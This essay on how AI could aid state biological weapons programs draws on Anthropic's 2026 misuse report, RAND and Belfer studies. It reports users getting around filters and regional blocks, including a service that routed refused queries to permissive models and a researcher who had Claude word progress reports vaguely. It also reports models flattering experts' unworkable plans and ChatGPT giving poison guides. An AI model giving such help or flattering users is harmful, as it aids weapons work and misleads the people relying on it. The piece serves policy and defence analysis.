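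The National Academies' other conclusion, that AI tools don't necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism, has held up better. Sundaram stresses that a weapon's designers must test it repeatedly in the real world. Governments can do that testing on a scale that individuals can't. If AI also makes governments' best designs more lethal, each release does more damage, and the break-even rate in the invented example falls. However, most governments don't seem to want a weapon that could cause a pandemic, so the added lethality matters mainly for the few that do and for the accidents they might have.

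### Why well-funded programs failed, and what AI could repair

In the past, money and trained staff were often not enough to build biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs with Aum Shinrikyo to try to explain why. She found that tacit knowledge builds up slowly in teams whose members work together for years, and that poor management, political interference and secrecy can easily break up those teams. A new Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took several years to get production working, even though it had documents and experienced people from older sites.

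If she is right, states have a smaller advantage than their budgets suggest, and AI might help them by making up for what their organisations lack. How much it could help depends on why a program failed. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the programs' histories and from recent tests of AI models.

| Cause of failure | Example | Could AI repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Aum's biologist had trained in the wrong field | Largely, if someone can judge the advice |
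| Missing practical skill | Stepnogorsk's slow start | Partly, by diagnosing problems that staff describe |
| Scientists who can't share results | Biopreparat's staff relied on indiscreet colleagues | Partly, but sharing weakens secrecy |
| Leaders who hear only good news | Aum's scientists exaggerated their progress | Probably not, and it could make things worse |
| Weak supervision and self-enrichment | Project Coast's managers | Hardly at all |
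| Military defeat or political change | Iraq in 1991, South Africa after 1989 | No |

AI could make the problem of flattering reports worse because the models are also inclined to flatter. Anthropic's testers found that when an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often developed it enthusiastically, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. One evaluator said that Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 also began with overly optimistic plans and that it readily corrected them when users objected, but a scientist afraid of disappointing a dictator may prefer not to object.

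AI would probably most help governments that have competent scientists and adequate laboratories but a few critical gaps in expertise, as Iraq did in the 1980s. A superpower's program already has leading specialists, so AI would mainly save them time, although the rice exercise suggests that the saving could be very large. A tiny or corrupt program may not be able to use good advice. Most of the historical programs on Seth Carus's list were small, so programs that struggled are a better guide than Biopreparat to what AI might change.

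This weakens the common assumption that governments gain little because they already have experts. It doesn't prove that governments gain more in total than lone actors, since that depends on how many people try and how often anyone releases a weapon.

### Would a smaller program be easier to hide?

A program that needs fewer scientists has fewer people who might defect or talk. Two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, did most to expose Biopreparat. If AI lets a government do the same work with a tenth of the staff, the next such program might stay secret for longer. This is an inference from the history and the falling size of research teams. Kaelber expects the number of people needed to produce a novel virus to keep falling, but he doesn't discuss how that would affect secrecy.

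Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose each scientist independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the program in any year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it within ten years is about 63% with 1,000 scientists and just under 10% with 100.

Small programs seem to have kept their secrets well, as Project Coast did until after apartheid ended. A smaller staff could also mean fewer accidents, because Carl Shulman's estimates of laboratory infections rise with the number of workers. A government that used AI to do more with the same number of people would gain neither benefit.

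The calculation assumes that everyone in a program knows enough to expose it, which was not true of Biopreparat. Pasechnik and Alibek were senior managers who knew far more than ordinary staff, and AI is more likely to replace junior researchers than directors. AI also can't hide other evidence of a program, such as the deaths at Sverdlovsk or Iraq's suspicious imports, and a program with fewer scientists would still need deliveries.

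Using AI leaves records, too. Companies can examine suspicious conversations and report them, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities, where appropriate, about misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A government can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, but those computers may then hold the records. An AI system that helped with every stage of a project could gather in one place the kind of knowledge that Biopreparat carefully divided among thousands of people. A defector with a copy of those records, or a foreign intelligence service that broke into the system, might learn more than Pasechnik knew. The program's security officers could delete the records or give each team a separate system, but scientists would then lose much of the AI's help with sharing results.

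## What have AI companies seen state-linked users do?

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could also help a biological weapons program. Four of the five projects had a stated link to a government. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and nothing it published shows that they were working on a weapon.

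The cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The company withholds the names of the countries, institutions and people involved because the users are working scientists and exposure could endanger them.

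### Five research projects

| Research | Institutional link | Claude model | What the filters did | Help given, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers; work planned at a military research institute | Not stated | Blocked the grant application | None with the application; later, editing of research documents |
| Avian influenza in mammals | A credible institution, not described as a state one | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the weakest class | Kept the work off stronger models | Limited; mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
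| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Opus 5 | Allowed it | A complete grant application in about an hour; no estimate of uplift |
| Venom toxins | State-supported research program | Not stated | Largely allowed it | Help with a catalogue of toxins and software to improve them; no estimate of uplift |
| Redesigned toxins | National public research program | Not stated | Largely allowed it | Help with design work and progress reports; no estimate of uplift |

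In May 2026 a user asked Claude to help write an application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, sometimes for months. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, but the company investigated further because a military site was involved. It found a commercial service that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military ties, access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

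The service also began sending questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which models these were or whether they produced answers. Anthropic later saw documents suggesting that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal, so blocking the application does not seem to have stopped the project.

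The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Bird flu of this kind has killed roughly half of people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between people. The plan was at a very early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus, which would make the group more capable than a novice with a plan and no laboratory.

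The orthopoxvirus application shows the greatest contrast between how much Claude did and how clearly dangerous the work was. Claude drafted everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Gounder describes the project as an attempt to help the viruses evade immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of its stated aim.

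In the venom case, the researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the toxins could paralyse people. Anthropic says international compliance assessments raise concerns about research on this class of toxins in the country concerned, and about that country's use of AI in such work. The US State Department has expressed similar concerns about China, though Anthropic doesn't name the country.

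The researcher in the last case also described much of the work as therapeutic. It covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher told Claude to describe both vaguely in quarterly progress reports. The vagueness could be a sign of a secret program, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from competitors.

Anthropic stopped only some of this work, despite headlines that it had "blocked" these efforts. The filters stopped the chikungunya application and limited the influenza researcher to weak models. In the other three cases, Claude did most of what the users asked, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

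Anthropic says the filters let the toxin research through by design. It had built them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on novel compounds. The company concludes that filters cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work, so it favours trusted access, which would limit its strongest biological capabilities to users it has checked. The cases support the complaint that safeguards designed around a lone novice are poorly suited to a state laboratory, whether or not these laboratories were doing anything wrong.

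### How typical the cases are

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many.

Without that number, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate even a rough rate of worrying research among these users. A comparison group is also missing. American and European scientists study dangerous viruses too, and Anthropic's location rules allow them to use its models. A similar search of their conversations might find as much dual-use research, or more.

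A state link is also a weak warning sign on its own, because governments fund a great deal of biology. A university laboratory with a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, is doing state-supported research. The military institute in the chikungunya case is a stronger sign, but armies also study diseases to protect their own troops. Gounder notes that a new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could give the Pentagon up to $2 billion of NIH money.

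### Conventional weapons and hacking

Anthropic also described six cases involving conventional weapons, in which the military purpose was usually much plainer. It linked four to a state or its arms industry. Three were in China. One user wrote specifications for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for a manufacturer hoping to supply the navy. Another, a defence researcher with ties to Chinese military institutes, built software for attacking air defences, with example targets in Taiwan. A third gathered intelligence on foreign microwave weapons for senior officials. In the fourth case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau sought goods, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic did not attribute the other two cases to a state. In one, Russians were developing a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic judged that they were freelancers and could not verify their claims of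 government funding. In the other, a cell in northern Yemen developed guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a rocket that seems to have failed. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, identifies the cell as part of the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement that governs territory much as Islamic State once did.

The users who developed weapons already had the relevant hardware and expertise. The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of software engineers, assigning several copies to write code, do research and review the results. This is consistent with Anthropic's exercises with biologists, where AI helped competent people fill a gap in their skills. The comparison is only an analogy, because Claude is best at software and a rocket program doesn't require living organisms.

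The hacking cases, by contrast, give terrorist-centred models some support. Anthropic found that AI had narrowed the gap between state hackers and individuals, who could now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes one operation in which two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in the Chinese province of Hunan, targeted roughly fifty organisations. A defender of terrorist-centred models could reasonably expect something similar in biology, although a biological weapon takes physical work that hacking mostly doesn't, since someone still has to obtain, grow and spread an organism.

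### Weapons developers or ordinary scientists?

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. He told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. He said that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing banned biological weapons, and that AI companies must therefore deny those countries' researchers access to such capable models.

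Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had also seen the report early. She said it provided real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

Both went further than Anthropic did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work. In its report, Anthropic concludes that "state actors of concern" are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls. It adds that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

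Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who has studied why governments start weapons programs, told Gounder that nobody could determine from these cases whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons program. The pathogens Anthropic described already make people ill in parts of the world, so scientists have good reason to study them. To judge a project, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding source, and other evidence that the country had an active program. Anthropic may have some of this information, but it withheld the names others would need to look for the rest.

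An expert in AI and biosecurity, speaking anonymously, gave Gounder a simpler explanation, that legitimate scientists in blocked countries wanted the same help their American and European colleagues get. Gounder lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Koblentz accepts that people who hide their location could be doing so to keep a weapons program secret, but says they could equally be acting out of ambition.

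The simpler explanation accounts well for the evasion. Anyone in a blocked country who wants to use Claude has to get around the block, whether they are designing a vaccine or a weapon, so evading it is almost no evidence of which they intend. The use of a military site for seemingly civilian research is more informative, and perhaps the deliberately vague progress reports are too.

In 2022, Russia reasoned much as Weber does when it treated American money and dangerous pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories as signs of a weapons program. Most governments did not accept that argument. Weber has better grounds, given the history of the Soviet program, but that history is evidence about one country, and Anthropic doesn't say which countries these scientists work in.

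Anthropic argues that research that looks innocent may still be suspect, because a scientist using Claude today might not know what a project is for, just as many of Biopreparat's staff did not. This is true, but it makes the suspicion very hard to test, because a sincere researcher's conversations would look the same in a weapons program as in a civilian one.

Both readings could be partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in 50 state-linked projects of this general kind serves a weapons program, and that those projects are three times as likely as the others to show the features that alarmed Anthropic. Each of the five cases would then have about a 6% chance of being weapons work. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one is would be about 26%. Koblentz would be right that it is a leap to call any of them a weapons program, and Weber would still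 have good reason to worry about the group.

### What a company can see, and what it has reason to publish

Anthropic can study only people who use Claude. A weapons program with strict security would probably not send its plans to an American company, and a government with its own computers doesn't need to. The Chinese researcher who built the air-defence software was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude. We can therefore probably learn more from the published cases about open or loosely guarded state science than about the most secret programs. Careless employees could still reveal something important, and Anthropic says users have accidentally disclosed secrets useful to defenders.

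The seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report don't include chemical weapons, although states have killed more people with them than with biological weapons since 1945. Some of the toxin research in the report is related, since the chemical weapons treaty also covers toxins. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic found no other misuse related to chemical weapons or found some and left it out.

Anthropic also had commercial interests at stake. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to go public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly. The timing may have been a coincidence, since Anthropic had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025 and is unlikely to have written this one in two days.

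Anthropic's political interests are easier to connect to the findings. In the same report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models. The Next Web reports that Beijing has rejected similar accusations from US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's chief executive already wanted to keep its technology from China, and evidence that state-linked scientists are evading the company's regional blocks strengthens the case for doing so. The evidence also supports the tighter limits on biology that Anthropic had placed on its newest models.

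These interests are a reason to be careful with the company's choice of cases and its wording, but not to assume that it invented the cases. Some of the details are embarrassing, and a company trying only to impress investors would probably not have volunteered that Opus 5 wrote a pox research proposal in an hour for a customer the company was supposed to exclude.

A more serious problem is that outsiders lack access to the evidence. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but readers have no transcripts to check. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected, who can better judge them. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases, but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. He argues in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*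 (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks.

### Users who ask openly

Reporting about OpenAI suggests that companies also see many users who look more like the lone actors in existing threat models. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by The Decoder, hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked since the summer of 2025 how to build biological weapons or make poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. The company suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law does not require it to.

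The ChatGPT users were open about what they wanted, but may have had no means of making it and, in many cases, no real intention of trying. The scientists in Anthropic's examples, by contrast, had laboratories and training, and mostly stated legitimate purposes. Neither group includes a confirmed weapons maker, so comparing hundreds of ChatGPT users with five cases or 35 research efforts does not show which kind of attacker is more dangerous. The numbers also come from different methods, since journalists reported the OpenAI figure and Anthropic selected its own examples.

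National security specialists seem to worry about both states and other actors. In a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, which Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two or three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would lower the barrier for both less-skilled actors and less-skilled states.

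Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Kaelber, responding to Anthropic's cases in October, criticised Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two AI specialists with experience of designing synthetic viruses, for encouraging complacency by dismissing the danger. He also rejects the view that AI will invent a virus that could end civilisation. But he doubts that stronger safeguards on general-purpose models would help prevent biological attacks as much as they might help prevent cyberattacks, because he thinks the most important AI tools for designing viruses and proteins are not chatbots. If he is right, even a complete record of what state scientists ask Claude would omit much of the AI that a weapons program might use.

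## What would change if states were the main concern?

If governments were the main concern, AI companies would have to rewrite almost every part of their threat models. Refusing dangerous requests, the safeguard they rely on most, would also achieve less, and protection would depend more on intelligence agencies, public health services and diplomats.

### The threat model, part by part

Righetti's model of lone actors starts with about 20 million people who have a science or engineering degree. A model of state programs would start with two governments if it included only the programs that the US State Department now asserts exist, or about ten if it used the historical peak. Averages mean little with so few cases, so an analyst would have to assess each government separately, for example by asking whether it is losing a war or fears its own citizens.

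Governments also differ too much to share a single profile. A security service that wants poisons for assassination has little in common with the Soviet program, and Iraq's program in the 1980s resembled neither. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that access to information isn't the main risk because states can hire experts. It is more concerned that biological design tools will let states make weapons that are easier to control and harder to trace. The study is probably right about Russia and China, but it underrates how much a program like Iraq's could gain from ordinary advice.

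A state takes years to develop a weapon, and most of the work looks like legitimate research. Biopreparat made real medicines, and Iraq presented its main biological weapons plant as an animal feed factory. AI would help with the analysis and paperwork that take up a scientist's week, as it did in the cases Anthropic published. A long program gives outsiders more chances to notice it, but each chance is weak because no single step has to look suspicious. The clearest evidence may come from stages that a lone actor would skip, such as field tests, storage and the training of troops.

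The tests would change too. Many existing ones measure whether AI helps novices to obtain a known agent, or how well a model answers an expert's questions. Scores on the second kind are approaching the maximum. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the research organisation SecureBio found in April 2026 that an early version of GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken its test of practical virology. But a government already employs virologists, and a high score doesn't show how much faster they would work with the model's help.

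A more useful test would give competent scientists a long project outside their specialty, a real laboratory and a model without safeguards, and compare their progress with that of a similar team without AI. They could work on harmless organisms, as the novices in the Massachusetts trial did. Anthropic's rice exercise came close, but it lasted only 16 hours, involved no laboratory work and had no comparison group. Better trials would be expensive. A 2025 laboratory study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found signs of uplift but had only ten participants. Tests would also need to continue to cover known agents, because some governments have struggled to produce them.

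Companies would have to look for different warning signs. A lone actor may reveal his intent with one question, as some ChatGPT users did when they asked how to make a poison. A state scientist's questions usually have an innocent explanation, so companies would need to look at who pays for the work, where it takes place, and whether several accounts are handling parts of the same project. UN inspectors caught Iraq in a similar way, by adding up imports that looked harmless individually.

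Finally, the model would have to include more kinds of harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points to laboratory accidents in illicit weapons programs as well as in ordinary research, and warns that AI will probably increase both the number of people doing advanced biological work and their speed. The model would also have to include coercion and covert attacks on a few people or on crops. Coercion is hard to count because a successful threat may leave no victims, and it has been rare because governments hide their illicit weapons programs.

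Sherwood-Randall and colleagues tried to capture this variety in January 2026 by collecting more than 40 scenarios from scientists, officials and biosecurity specialists. They had experts score a shortlist for deaths and for economic, environmental, political and geopolitical damage. An attack that killed few people could still score highly if it drove countries out of the Biological Weapons Convention or brought nuclear powers closer to war.

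### Why refusals and filters do less

Content filters work best against someone who has no alternative. A person without training or colleagues may give up when a chatbot refuses to help, but a government team can ask one of its own specialists, rephrase the question as vaccine research, or use another model, as the service behind the chikungunya application did.

A team can also try more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's checks stop 95% of the accounts a weapons program opens. If the program opens 20 accounts and the company judges each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. The company therefore has to look for links between accounts. Once it finds one of them, it can search for others with the same payment method or employer, so it no longer judges the remaining 19 independently.

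Filters would still be worth having. They slow a program down, push it towards weaker models and leave records that investigators can use. They may also stop a scientist at a state institute who is acting alone, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins did.

### Trusted access

Trusted access checks each user, so it works well against a stranger who falsely claims to be a virologist. It is much less effective when a government lies about the purpose of a real virologist's work, because the government can supply a genuine university address, a publication record and a letter from a ministry.

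Checks on customers can miss a state weapons program. In the 1980s an American culture collection legally sold anthrax bacteria to Iraqi institutions, with the US government's approval, and Iraq used some of what it bought in its weapons program. If an AI company had checked the staff of the front companies for Project Coast, South Africa's chemical and biological weapons program, it would have found some honest chemists who didn't know whom they worked for.

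Checks would work better if they covered the project as well as the person. A company could ask for an approved research plan, limit access to the tasks in that plan and repeat the check when the work moved to a military site. That would cost money, and a small university might struggle to comply. The company might also lack the expertise to assess the plans.

### Stolen and published models

A government that steals a model's weights can use the model without an account. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection against such theft. Level one should stop amateurs, level two professional hackers looking for an easy target, level three criminal syndicates and insiders, and level four most operations by the leading cyber powers. Level five should withstand even the operations those powers care about most, and Nevo and colleagues thought a company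 would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Better protection against model theft would matter most for governments that are good at hacking but have no leading AI industry, such as North Korea's. It would matter less for China, which has strong models of its own. Even in North Korea's case, the benefit is limited to the difference in capability between the best model it could steal and the best one it could download.

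That difference depends on what developers publish. Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, its 2024 system for predicting the structures of biological molecules. Scientists objected in an open letter, and the company released the code and weights within six months. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only 3% of biological AI models have any safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

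Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the danger by training a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. It found that this version was weaker than its closed model o3 and at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. That was a sensible reason to publish these models, but the comparison is less reassuring as a general rule, because if every developer compares its model with the latest open-weight one, small increases in capability can add up to a large increase.

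American limits also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. BioMap has built a protein model with 100 billion parameters, and ByteDance has launched a rival to AlphaFold 3. A limit on open-weight models would therefore keep a capability from a third country only if both the United States and China adopted it.

All these controls mainly delay a state's program. If published models reach a given ability one year after the best closed ones, denying a government the closed ones delays it by at most a year. That might have mattered to Iraq, whose serious biological weapons effort lasted less than a decade before a war ended it, but it would have mattered far less to the Soviet Union, whose program lasted about six decades.

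The table compares the main measures. Nobody has measured how well they work against a state, so the entries are judgements based on the history and the recent evidence.

| Measure | Lone actor | State without leading AI models | State with its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Strong while no open-weight model is as good | Some delay | Little effect |
| Trusted access | Strong, except against insiders | Moderate; the state can vouch for its scientists | Little effect |
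| Protection of weights | Indirect; prevents leaks | Strong if it can stop state hackers | Little effect |
| Limits on open-weight models | Strong if most countries join | Strong if most countries join | Little effect |
| Checks on DNA orders | Strong | Moderate | Weak; it can make its own |
| Tracing an attack to its source | Weak if the attacker expects to die | Moderate | Moderate |
| Fast detection and response | Limits the damage | Limits the damage and the incentive | Limits the damage and the incentive |

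### RAND's nine defences

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026), whose lead author is Steph Guerra, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It covers only events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19 and focuses on preventing a release rather than coping with one. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), it sorts possible attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research comes close to America's.

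The attackers who are easiest to block tend to be the hardest to deter. Violent groups driven by ideology, for example, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a poorly trained individual, but it mostly won't stop a state program or a well-funded group, so defenders have to persuade those attackers that an attack isn't worthwhile.

RAND's answer is nine overlapping defences. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes the four aims into which they fall:

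- **Managing information.** Governments and developers would control the most dangerous biological data and design tools. Guerra favours tiers of access, with legitimate scientists able to use the datasets most open to misuse.
- **Disrupting access to materials.** The main example is checking orders for synthetic DNA. The leaders of the top AI companies endorsed an approach to this in June 2026, as Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes.
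- **Detecting misuse early.** AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies would pool warning signs that each of them might otherwise dismiss as noise.
- **Deterring attackers.** Preparing to contain an outbreak quickly is part of this aim, because it makes an attack less likely to succeed.

Pooling warning signs is probably the most useful of these measures against a state, because a weapons program spreads its activity over many suppliers. A DNA company might receive an order that looks harmless and an AI company might receive a question that looks harmless, while an intelligence agency knows that both came from a military institute. But this would require companies to share customers' data with governments, and foreign scientists would have good reason to object.

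Guerra accepts that advanced adversaries can get around controls on materials and models, since some can grow what they need without buying DNA and some can design a pathogen without AI. ScholarPeer adds that several of RAND's defences weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest ones would take more than four years to build. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, so there may be time to build some of these defences.

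The finding that states are easier to deter is convincing for the very large releases RAND considers, because they would probably kill many of the attacker's own citizens. But no state or terrorist has ever used biological or chemical weapons on that scale, so RAND's scope excludes every past attack. Russia has used poisons in assassination attempts and Syria has used chemical weapons against rebels. Neither kind of attack threatens the government's own supporters, and both countries have shown little apparent fear of punishment.

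The threat of retaliation can deter a government from using a weapon without deterring it from making one. Saddam Hussein held back his biological missiles in 1991, but the threat hadn't stopped his scientists from filling them. Once the missiles were filled, an accident was possible even if he never ordered a launch.

### Attribution and resilience

Deterrence usually depends on attribution, meaning the ability to work out who was responsible. A simplified calculation shows how it fits with other defences. Suppose a government will attack only if

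(1 − *r*) × *G* > *a* × *P* + *B*

Here *G* is what the attacker would gain if the victim had no defences, *r* is the share of that gain the defences prevent, *a* is the chance that others identify the attacker, *P* is what it would lose from the punishment, and *B* is the harm to its own side.

If *G* is 100, *P* is 200, *B* is 20, and *r* and *a* are both 0.2 (all invented values), the attacker gains 80 and loses 60, so the attack is worthwhile. Raising *a*, the chance of identification, to 0.4 increases the loss to 100, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Raising *r* to 0.5 instead has the same effect because it reduces the gain to 50.

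Punishment means little to a ruler who expects to lose power anyway. If *P* is zero, the defences would have to prevent more than 80% of the gain before the attack stopped being worthwhile. Saddam's 1991 order seems to have been meant for this situation, so deterrence may be weakest in the situation a government keeps such weapons for.

Attribution has been slow. Russia admitted responsibility for the Sverdlovsk outbreak 13 years after it happened, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on Ivins. Genetic evidence may speed this up, because laboratories tend to edit and join DNA in their own ways. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that a machine-learning system in a 2020 competition identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of engineered DNA samples.

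A system that is wrong nearly one time in five is useful for choosing whom to investigate, but it is a poor basis for retaliation. It can recognise only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and most of those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are missing. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the data would have to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold to cover them. A secret military laboratory would presumably contribute no data, so the system might attribute its work to an innocent laboratory with similar practices. An attacker could also try to cause this error deliberately.

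Because attribution is uncertain, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose "deterrence by resilience", which means detecting outbreaks so early, and recovering from them so quickly, that an attacker expects to gain little even if nobody identifies him. They recommend routine genetic analysis of wastewater, as well as laboratories and factories that can switch to emergency work and hospitals that can run clinical trials at short notice.

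One of their scenarios is a state that releases a respiratory disease whose serious effects appear only after six months. They think a determined program could probably carry out the release, so they hope to notice it early and limit its effects. They also give two reasons to think such an attack is unlikely soon. The disease could spread back to the attacker, and the necessary laboratories would be hard to hide completely.

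Resilience works without anyone having to guess which actor is dangerous. Faster detection would help after a terrorist attack, a leak from a state laboratory or a natural outbreak. But in 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health services, including $8.9 billion for work such as disease monitoring and laboratories. A court ordered it to restore money to the 23 states that sued and to Washington, DC, but not to the other states.

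Resilience has limits against states. Better monitoring in Boston would not protect people whose own government poisons them, as Saddam Hussein's did at Halabja. Vaccine stockpiles can also alarm a rival, because a country that has protected its own population could attack with less fear of the consequences. Publishing the plans and sharing the vaccines would reduce that suspicion. Guerra also argues for openness because a rapid response deters attackers only if they have seen it work.

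### Inspections and talks with China

A treaty with inspectors would address state programs more directly than any AI safeguard. Diplomats have spent decades on proposals for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible measures, including declarations, visits and sampling. Negotiators then worked on a protocol until July 2001, when the United States rejected it. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories.

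Both objections still have some force, because legal and illegal laboratories can contain much the same equipment. But inspections can be useful without proving innocence, because a program that has to keep false records, clear its laboratories before each visit and coach its staff will work more slowly and make more mistakes. Still, Iraq hid its weapons from UN inspectors for about four years, even though those inspectors had far greater powers than most governments would accept today.

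The political difficulty was clear during an exchange of visits in the 1990s. Russian officials toured sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories in return. President Trump proposed a technical solution in September 2025, telling the UN General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. Such a system could compare publications, purchases and satellite images far faster than people can, but it couldn't make a government open a locked building, and other countries might not trust software built by the United States.

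A narrower option already exists for investigating alleged attacks. The UN secretary-general can send experts without the Security Council's approval, and did so in Syria in 2013. The experts still need the host country's permission to enter, and they can't search for secret programs.

Cooperation with China would make most of these measures more effective. Guerra argues that controls and early warning systems won't work if they cover only half the globe. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a structured dialogue with China on AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism. They also propose a separate network that would include leaders of AI companies from both countries.

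Nuclear terrorism is a sensible model. The two governments can discuss lone actors without accusing each other, and both would suffer in a pandemic. They could probably agree on checks for DNA orders, or on warning each other about laboratory accidents, long before they agreed to inspect each other's military institutes. In diplomacy, a threat model centred on terrorists may be the easiest way to start reducing the danger from states.

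### What a focus on states would cost

The most immediate harm would be to medicine. In the week that RAND published its study, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Axios reports that the company also said it did not offer this kind of research ability generally in its most capable model. Filters that block whatever might help an expert state team inconvenience almost everyone who works on viruses or toxins, whereas few scientists are inconvenienced by filters that block only recipes for known weapons.

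Some of the burden on scientists would depend on their nationality. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies but also led to charges against academics, many of which prosecutors later dropped. The department ended it after concluding that it had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, Xie and colleagues (2023) found widespread fear, which led some to consider leaving the country or to avoid applying for federal grants. AI companies that treated a Chinese name or address as a warning sign would repeat the mistake, and would miss anyone working for a government they hadn't thought to suspect.

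Judging users by their institutions and projects would be fairer than judging them by nationality, but only slightly if every institution on the list were in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Users would also need a way to appeal. A scientist who loses access because of a classified tip can't easily show that the tip is wrong.

A false accusation against a government can do far more damage than one against a suspected terrorist, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. AI companies could unintentionally add to this risk. If a company told the authorities that a foreign institute had asked about smallpox, an official who already suspected that country might treat the report as confirmation. Companies should therefore report what they saw and how common such activity is among ordinary laboratories, and leave the conclusion to people with other evidence.

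More attention to states could also encourage an arms race. If the United States paid teams of experts to test in classified laboratories whether AI could design novel agents, other countries might think it was building weapons, and Russia would certainly accuse it of doing so. Testing on harmless organisms and publishing the general results would help reduce suspicion, though testers would have to withhold some details.

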